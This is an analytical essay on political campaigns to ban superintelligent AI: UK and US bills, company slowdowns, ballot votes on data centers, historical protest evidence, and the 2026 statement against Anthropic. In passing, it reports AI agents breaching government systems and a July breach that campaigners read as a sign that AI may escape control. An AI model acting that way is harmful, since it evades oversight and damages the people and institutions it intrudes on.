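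The breach gave Sobel a better argument for a bill that he and ControlAI would probably have introduced anyway. The text was drafted before the breach, and Sobel had already asked the government to make "the pursuit of superintelligence illegal" in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). He also worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have created a "kill switch" for dangerous AI and, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law. After July, he cited both the breach and ControlAI's coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*.

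Sobel's bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage British security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition doesn't require measuring intelligence. It would be a crime to work on such a system or to recklessly disregard the risk of creating one, even if the work was meant to produce benefits. The bill also restricts what it calls precursors. The government would have to track large suppliers of computing power and make developers take precautions against improving certain skills in AI systems, such as hacking and manipulating people. Automated AI research, in which AI systems set the direction of the work without human approval at each stage, would itself be a crime. That ban would immediately affect Google DeepMind, which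 has its headquarters in London.

| | FLI's 2025 statement | Sanders–Casar bill | Sobel's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the state |
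| What else it restricts | Nothing | Other advanced AI, until a new department has set rules | Computing power, dangerous skills and automated AI research |
| Heaviest penalty | None | 20 years in prison, or dissolution of the company | Life in prison, or a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

The American and British bills resemble each other more than either resembles FLI's sentence. Both define superintelligence partly by its power over the state, restrict precursors, and require the government to seek an international ban. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Sanders's and Casar's staff may have used ControlAI's draft, consulted the same experts, or reached the same ideas independently, since lawyers who try to define superintelligence run into the same difficulties.

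ControlAI has had less success with the British government. In December 2025, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A month later the House of Lords debated an international moratorium. In his opening speech, Lord Hunt, who had asked for the debate, thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Conservative peer Baroness Neville-Jones agreed about the danger but did not think a moratorium was possible while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, who had talked with colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable.

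Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). On September 28 a minister repeated that Britain would leave most AI to its existing regulators (UK Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Ten days later ministers still could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

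Bills from backbenchers rarely become law without government support, and Sobel's seems to have stalled. Parliament had scheduled the bill's next debate for November 13. But Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on November 19 as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, so MPs presumably never debated Sobel's bill there. ControlAI changed what Parliament discussed and gave its supporters a detailed text to rally around, but it had not changed the law.

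### Senator Warren and the politicians of September

Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI on September 16, 2026, the day after FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, but too much else was happening to attribute her support to the assembly. Sanders held a briefing on AI for fellow senators that same week, according to the Associated Press, and a colleague's briefing is at least as likely to influence a senator as a conference. Amodei had called for slower development a few days earlier, and a researcher had just left Anthropic with a warning about extinction.

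Other politicians were moving in the same direction before the assembly. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, backed a pause in AI development on September 10 (Common Dreams, *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*, 2026). In the days after the assembly, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland published a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster work on independent oversight of AI companies. The Associated Press attributed these moves partly to the 2028 presidential race. Sanders told Wu, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026).

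The timing of Warren's endorsement is therefore consistent with the assembly having influenced it, but there is little other evidence that it did. The assembly is better seen as one of several events that made the position respectable for Democrats within about two weeks. FLI's theory of common knowledge predicts roughly this pattern, but it would look the same if ambitious politicians were simply rushing toward a newly popular issue.

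### Other explanations

The breach is the strongest alternative to the campaigns as an explanation for what happened after July. Before it, the only serious proposals to ban superintelligence came from campaigners and the legislators they worked with. Within about two months of it, a senator, a House caucus leader and more than 70 British parliamentarians were calling for a ban. Public opinion alone can't explain the change, because most Americans had already told pollsters in 2025 that they didn't want superintelligence under current conditions.

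But politicians could respond to the July breach in different ways. OpenAI described it as a cyber incident, and the obvious response to that was a cybersecurity rule, like the June order that followed Mythos. Some legislators proposed emergency shutdown powers. Others shared the campaigners' interpretation that the breach was an early sign that nobody could control superintelligence. In Britain, the campaigners also had a bill ready. The campaigns therefore probably mattered most by preparing a response that politicians could use when something alarming happened. PauseAI's plans assume a disaster, and the July breach, which was far milder, supports the assumption that an incident can quickly win legislators' support.

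Politicians also relied heavily on warnings from the industry. Lord Hunt quoted Amodei in the Lords, and Sanders's March announcement quoted Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. According to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), technology executives were asking the United Nations to act when Sanders unveiled his bill in September. An executive's admission that the product is dangerous is more persuasive than an activist's warning because it goes against the company's interest.

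The executives' warnings are hard to separate completely from the campaigns. In January 2026, four months after hunger strikers had asked him for such a statement, Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Lord Hunt quoted the remark to the Lords within days, and Sanders's office repeated it in March. The tiny protest may have led to Hassabis's statement, but nobody has shown that it did, and interviewers might have asked him the question anyway.

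Fear of job losses explains less. Sanders began his remarks at the assembly by saying that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, Stan reported. Such fears make voters and legislators more hostile to AI companies, and may have made a ban easier to propose. But a politician responding only to lost jobs would propose taxes, retraining or a share of the profits, as Sanders did in June. Proposing a ban on superintelligence also requires believing that nobody could control it.

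### What companies and governments did in November

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of building a new model, by at least six weeks. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

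Just before this, on November 18, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The 14-day wait is directly relevant to that complaint, and Anthropic had reason to care about its reputation because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. However, Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September, and a company is unlikely to replan a large training run in 12 days because of a petition. The statement probably did not cause the delay, though it might have affected when and how Anthropic announced it.

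The concession was also small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei also proposed legislation to slow development, but Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that safety experts warned it would still allow dangerous progress. Casar replied, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

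On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal resembles FLI's demand for proof of safety first, but it lets the companies set the limits themselves and omits FLI's condition of public consent. Altman had already joined Amodei and Musk in asking for government guardrails in September. Pressure from the companies' own staff, many of whom had asked governments for help with a slowdown, may have mattered most, because a company can ignore a stranger's signature more easily than the prospect of losing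 its researchers.

Burnham also called on governments, in a speech on November 30, to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

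The link to campaigners is stronger here than for either company. The September letter that ControlAI published had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue an agreement on superintelligence. Ben Lake, the Welsh MP who opened the November 19 debate, repeated the request, and PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street two days later. Burnham adopted the forum they had suggested but not the prohibition, and Business Quarter reported that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI law. That put off even the milder bill called for in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a report from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs. There are other reasons for Burnham's choice. Britain had hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, any G20 president needs an agenda, and by then AI agents had breached government systems in Australia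 and the United States.

Public pressure had the least visible connection with the talks between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no such agreement in the written statements released afterward.

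China's account, that AI should stay "always under human control", repeated a position Xi had already taken in a Shanghai speech, which Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quoted in September. Trump's position had changed more, since he had told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders, Representative Ro Khanna and Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, had all asked him to negotiate with Xi. Trump had little reason to follow Sanders or Khanna, though Steinhauser made the case in the conservative Washington Examiner. Officials worried about hacking had a more direct interest in talking to China, and the two governments had set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September. Without a published text, it is hard to say that policy changed at all.

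### The votes on data centers

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that they voted to restrict construction almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

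Public opposition was binding here, but never on superintelligence. Ballot measures let voters decide an issue themselves instead of petitioning politicians. Local governments in the United States also control most decisions about land, so residents did not have to persuade Congress or the president. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and they also need China to cooperate.

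Opponents of data centers also had different complaints, citing their utility bills, water use and air pollution, which residents can see or measure. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible can still vote against a data center that is noisy and raises the price of electricity. FLI's texts gave Sanders arguments for a national moratorium, but there is no sign that they persuaded anyone in these towns.

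The votes could still slow the AI race a little, since each rejected site delays AI companies and raises their costs. But a company can look for a site in another county or country. The restrictions also apply to data centers that stream films much as they do to those that train frontier models, and they would not stop a company from building more dangerous AI with the computers it already has.

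## Whether outside pressure helps or harms work inside government

Campaigners think officials take private advice more seriously when they also face public pressure. Insiders worry that this pressure will make officials stop listening to anyone who shares the campaigners' cause. People have campaigned loudly about AI for only about three years, too short a time to settle the question, so the best evidence comes from older movements.

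### Rain and the Tea Party

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because large protests happen where many people already agree with them. A district with ten thousand marchers might have elected a sympathetic politician anyway. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to get around this problem. The conservative Tea Party movement held more than 500 rallies on April 15, 2009, the day US income taxes were due, and between 440,000 and 810,000 people came. Once the researchers had allowed for some places being rainier than others in April, rain that day was a matter of chance, so comparing wet counties with dry ones was close to running a randomized trial.

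On average, 0.16% of a county's residents attended the 2009 protests, and rain cut attendance by about half. Counties where it stayed dry had about 13% more local organizers the following year than rainy counties, and about twice the turnout at the next Tax Day rallies. An extra 0.1% of the population protesting in 2009 raised the Republican share of the vote in 2010 by 1.9 percentage points. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. Repeating the analysis with rainfall on other dates from 1980 to 2008 never produced as large an effect.

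Rain also reduced newspaper coverage of the movement that week by about a fifth to a quarter, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the marchers and how much from people who read about them. The researchers reject the explanation that rallies work by showing politicians what voters already think. Rain on one day is unrelated to voters' opinions, so a politician misled by a small, wet rally would correct the mistake over time, but the effect on votes in Congress did not fade. They conclude that rallies bring together strangers who go on organizing, which supports PauseAI's belief that a march is worth holding for the group that continues afterward.

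The Tea Party drew much larger crowds relative to population, though. The 1,000 people who marched in London in November 2026 were about 0.01% of the city's population, less than a tenth of the average Tea Party turnout. The Tea Party was also pushing one of the two main parties in a direction it already leaned. It changed who sat in Congress and how they voted, but it did not win over the Obama administration, which it opposed. An AI campaign facing an unwilling White House could hope for similar changes in Congress, but only as fast as elections allow.

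### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) examined whether tactics mattered in Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Democratic presidential candidates gained 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Wasow followed the same counties over time, which controls for permanent differences between them but not for everything else that changed.

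Wasow's test of violent protest is stronger. Martin Luther King's assassination on April 4, 1968, set off 137 violent protests, and rain kept some places calmer. He estimates that the violence caused a 1.5 to 7.9% shift among white voters toward the Republicans that November. Rain later in April, when few protests took place, had no significant effect on the vote, so the weather itself was probably not the cause. He simulated the election 10,000 times without the violence, and Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the runs.

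Hardly any voters see a protest in person, so Wasow looked for the effect in the news. Nonviolent protests predicted front-page headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights the next day, while violent protests predicted those about riots. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly. Many people support the campaign against superintelligence but few treat the issue as a priority, so the rise should encourage campaigners. The fall suggests that they would need a bill ready when public concern rose.

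Campaigners against superintelligence should not expect effects as large as those of the civil rights protests. News coverage helped civil rights protesters most when police or vigilantes attacked peaceful marchers, and people who march against superintelligence have not faced comparable violence. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Ryan Enos warned that racial tension was near its twentieth-century peak in the civil rights era and that the riots of that time were far more destructive than recent unrest.

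### Experiments on radical flanks

A movement's extremists can change how people see its moderates, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. Trevor Levin worries that radical proposals make their allies look unreasonable, which would be a negative effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested for radical flank effects in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about the climate, they randomly varied what participants read about a movement's radical faction. The description of the moderate faction stayed the same, so any change in its support had to come from what participants read about the radicals.

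Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used tactics such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, and readers identified with them more. Radical tactics produced this effect, rather than a radical agenda.

Two of the same researchers, Feinberg and Willer, had earlier run six experiments with Chloe Kovacheff on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people identified less with a cause after reading about protests that were harmful or highly disruptive. The researchers call this the activist's dilemma, since extreme protests also attract attention. The two findings are compatible, because extremists may make people think less of a movement as a whole but more of a moderate group within it by comparison.

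Other results are mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports experiments in which participants read invented newspaper articles about protests. One experiment, with 485 people in Britain, concerned a university that was cutting back on sustainable catering, and the presence of a radical flank increased support for the moderates. Another, with 455 people in the US, concerned fracking, and the radical flank's only effect was to reduce support for the radicals. Researchers also surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The survey is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments because people were not randomly assigned to hear about the protest, but it concerns a real campaign.

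The main AI groups differ more in their demands than in their tactics. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all want a ban or a pause and pursue it lawfully. If Simpson, Willer and Feinberg are right that tactics matter more than agendas, then a peaceful call for prohibition will do little to make mandatory standards look moderate. All these studies measured public opinion, whereas an insider depends on a handful of officials who know the groups personally. Those officials may be quicker than the public either to tell the groups apart or to hold a grudge.

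### When interest groups go public

Ken Kollman studied the choice from the lobbyists' side in *Outside Lobbying* (1998), using interviews with lobbyists and opinion polls. He argues that groups mobilize the public to show legislators that voters already care about an issue, or to make voters care more. Showing that voters care is easy when they do, because they write letters with little prompting, and hard when they don't. A flood of letters therefore gives a legislator evidence of public concern that a lobbyist's word cannot.

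Groups go public mostly on issues where opinion favors them and prefer to lobby quietly when their positions are unpopular. A prohibition on superintelligence polls well, but voters give the issue low priority, so campaigners cannot yet show legislators an angry electorate and are mostly trying to create one.

Kollman's account also explains why insiders are wary. A weak public campaign shows officials how few voters care. An official who thought that ignoring AI safety was politically risky learns from a failed march that it isn't. The rally of two dozen people outside OpenAI in October 2026 may have hurt insiders in this way, though Wasow's results suggest that officials respond mainly to news coverage, which small rallies rarely get.

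### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent for campaigning against a hostile White House is the US movement for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. Like the October 2025 sentence, it was simple enough to fit on a ballot, and it put off the question of what would follow. Voters in western Massachusetts, including many who voted for Ronald Reagan the same day, approved the freeze that November.

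The nuclear freeze campaign grew quickly after Reagan took office promising a large arms buildup. On June 12, 1982, about a million people gathered in New York. Freeze measures passed in nine of the ten states that voted on them that year, and polls put support for a freeze at around 70%. Reagan suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement, much as David Sacks later blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The FBI found that the Soviets had tried to influence the movement but did not control it.

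The nuclear freeze campaign never won a freeze. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weakened, nonbinding version in May 1983, by 278 to 149. The Senate set it aside that October. The Democratic Party put the freeze in its 1984 platform, but its candidate lost 49 states to Reagan.

Insiders got more from the nuclear freeze movement than its organizers did. Moderate Democrats in the House, including Les Aspin and Al Gore, used the public mood to bargain with the White House. They supported the new MX missile, and in return Reagan softened his position in arms talks. Some members voted for the freeze and, a few weeks later, for money to test the MX. Many freeze activists saw this as betrayal, and it shows that insiders may use a campaign's public pressure for goals other than the campaign's own. Despite the administration's opposition, Congress later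 capped the number of MX missiles and restricted tests of anti-satellite weapons.

Historians disagree about whether the nuclear freeze movement changed Reagan. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the campaigns against the bomb, credits them with pushing Reagan toward negotiation. The timing helps his case, because Reagan proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons in May 1982, when the freeze movement was near its height. Paul Lettow argues instead that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the freeze and built up the arsenal to bring the Soviets to the table. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates his turn toward negotiation to late 1983 and attributes it to a series of frights. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Moscow may have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations to attack, and Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television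 film about nuclear war.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Reagan privately dreaded nuclear war, and he had more room to act on that fear when most voters wanted him to negotiate. Television executives had a reason to make the film because the public was already anxious. But the treaty that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, which eliminated medium-range ground-launched missiles, came seven years after the first ballots and also depended on a new Soviet leader. A campaign that took that long would be too slow if superintelligence arrived in two or three years.

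The nuclear freeze differs from a ban on superintelligence in several ways. Governments owned every nuclear weapon, so a freeze would have limited their own actions, while a ban on superintelligence would stop private companies that have customers and shareholders. Some people expect superintelligence to cure diseases, a benefit nobody expected from more warheads. Satellites could be used to count missile silos, but they can't show what a data center is training. Everyone had also seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city, which is why a film could frighten a president.

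### Genetically modified crops

Europe's campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops won much more of what it asked for, and did so faster. American GM soybeans reached European ports in late 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease could probably pass to humans. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and small farmers' groups asked for labels on GM food and then for a halt to new crops. Shoppers were receptive because they had just learned not to trust official reassurances about beef.

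Campaigners against GM food pressured supermarkets before they had persuaded governments. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and most of its larger rivals followed within about a year. Each company could switch suppliers at modest cost and would lose customers if it was the last to do so. Competition therefore pushed the supermarkets toward caution, unlike competition between AI labs. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, announced that they would block new approvals until the European Union had stricter rules. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

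Officials then used the deadlock to write stricter rules. The European Commission wanted approvals to resume because the United States and other exporters were preparing a trade complaint, but environment ministers would not agree without concessions. The 2003 rules required companies to trace GM ingredients and to label any food in which GM material made up more than 0.9% of an ingredient. A petition could not have set that threshold, which supports the insiders' usual claim about detail. But officials could write rules this strict only because the protests had made the old ones unworkable. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban the cultivation of approved GM crops, and more than half quickly did so for all or part of their territory.

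European rules favored campaigners against GM crops. Companies needed approval before selling a crop, and a minority of governments could block approval by refusing to vote yes. Opponents of AI in the United States need a majority to pass a law, though the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence statement would give them the same advantage if it became law. American campaigners have done best when they were trying to block something, as when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

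The scientific evidence is less favorable to the campaign against GM crops. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 research projects, carried out over 25 years by more than 500 independent groups, and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. Public pressure produced strict rules without a matching danger, so a strict rule is poor evidence that the campaign behind it was right. For people in Sacks's position, this is the main lesson. A campaigner can answer that mistakenly refusing a soybean does much less harm than mistakenly building something nobody can control.

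The European victory against GM crops also did not extend beyond Europe. Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina went on planting them, and European livestock ate imported GM feed. The partial victory was still worthwhile for people who did not want to eat GM food, but a European ban on superintelligence would protect nobody if a company in California or China built it anyway.

### Violence and threats

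Most of the movement's protests have been peaceful, but a few people linked to it have not been. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat from a man formerly active in Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member and abandoned nonviolence, and that it had alerted the police and the AI companies. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a young man who had posted in PauseAI's public online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no role in the organization. Its American branch opened its lobbying conference in Washington the day after the attack.

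Groups that say AI companies may kill everyone should expect to be asked why force would be wrong. Their answers are partly moral and partly practical. Burning down one executive's house would not stop the other companies, and would give governments a reason to treat campaigners as a security threat. Wasow's estimates and the six experiments on extreme protest both suggest that such an attack would also reduce public support for the campaigners.

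The radical flank experiments suggest the opposite, since violence made the moderates look better by comparison. PauseAI would be mistaken to count on this effect, because the participants read about two clearly labeled factions, while a congressional aide who hears that the suspect used PauseAI's chat server may not distinguish the group from the suspect. A group can benefit from the contrast only if people see it as separate, which is a practical reason for PauseAI to condemn violence promptly and for its rule that protesters must obey the law. An open chat server makes this separation harder to maintain, because anyone can join and an organization can't vet every member.

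### Party politics and other grievances

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 9, 2026. Attacks on the people raising the alarm surged too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes long threads on X that claimed to expose AI critics as part of a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist agendas. He writes that industry insiders and political groups amplified these claims, which gained influence with several politicians and the White House. Johnston runs a group that investigates AI companies, so he is not a neutral source, but he concedes that well-funded organizations are promoting the message about AI risk.

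The backlash is the best evidence that louder campaigning can hurt insiders, but the order of events limits how much blame the campaigners deserve. Sacks accused Anthropic, then the most prominent insider, of fear-mongering before the Future of Life Institute published its statement. Staying quiet would not have protected the safety groups in 2025. If the campaign closed off any opportunities for insiders, a frightening new model created bigger ones. In June 2026, with the public campaign much larger, the White House did more on frontier AI than it had the year before.

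The nuclear freeze shows how an issue can become partisan even when its supporters don't want it to. Voters of both parties backed the freeze in 1982, but after the Democrats adopted it, later debates about it were also debates about Reagan. The proposed ban on superintelligence could become partisan too. A Democrat and an independent who usually votes with the Democrats wrote the American bill, while Republicans have mostly backed milder proposals. Steve Bannon and Marsha Blackburn help keep the question open on the right, but neither has sponsored a ban.

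Superintelligence campaigners also need allies who don't share their main fear. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, says that AI will not exterminate humanity, but thinks the idea may help fuel a movement against big technology companies, whose actual conduct is bad enough to justify one. Critics like Merchant are useful allies in a march against OpenAI, but their other grievances could displace superintelligence, which is the risk Anton Leicht described. Construction unions often want data centers built, so even people worried about jobs are divided.

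Opponents treat the alliance as one general hostility to AI. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a critic of Dario Amodei blamed him for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which has contributed to the opposition to data centers. The critic assumes that talk of extinction makes people angrier about things like electricity bills. That may be true, but residents near a proposed site had their own reasons to object. Either way, the companies have to deal with the anger, which gives them a reason to want regulation that would calm people down.

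### "Not a safe AI company"

In 2023 Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. In November 2026 the same nonprofit published *The MisAnthropic Statement* against his company, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". According to the preamble, the statement singles out Anthropic, although rivals are in the same race, because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and profits from that reputation.

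The nonprofit's own charges were more specific. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it accused Anthropic of pitching self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy in February, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The leak of Anthropic's draft bill a month earlier made the last charge easier to believe.

About 430 people had signed the statement by the evening of November 19 (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and the number more than doubled over the next five days. The signers included the heads of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and both main branches of PauseAI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, whose organization mostly works through private memos, also signed, so the statement did not simply set campaigners against insiders. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as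 possible, signed too. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything". The center said in its press release (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026) that it had "joined" the coalition, but a week later it said in its newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*) that it had led the effort.

The organizers held such a group together with ambiguous wording. For example, the statement says Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which a safety advocate can read as a complaint that the rules were too weak and Verdon as a complaint that there were rules at all. The phrase also resembles Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Officials who want no regulation can now quote Anthropic's safety critics against any bill the company supports, including ones those critics liked, such as California's SB 53. But the statement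 also helped the safety groups by showing that they are not a front for Anthropic, after the White House had implied for a year that they were.

Anthropic's leaders had already given their main defense, which is that nobody can stop the race alone and it is better to have a careful company at the front. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the statement and answered this argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is not confident about whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than others, but he says that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. He complains that Amodei, asked on television in September whether AI could kill everyone, changed the subject and then said the chance of things going wrong was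 "not all that high".

Another reply is that the statement punishes the wrong behavior. Anthropic attracts this criticism because it warned people and made promises. A company that had done neither would have no safety reputation to attack, so executives elsewhere might conclude that silence is safer. Anthropic already faced political risk over its warnings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that the company told investors its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Soares's argument partly meets this objection, since he faults Anthropic for acting against its own warnings, not for giving them.

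The statement did not deter investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the most in any public offering, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The statement may matter more to researchers choosing an employer, since many joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Officials will find it hard to use because its signers agree that Anthropic is dangerous but not on what to ask of a government. Verdon would let Anthropic's competitors move faster, while ControlAI's Andrea Miotti wants Parliament to send them to prison.
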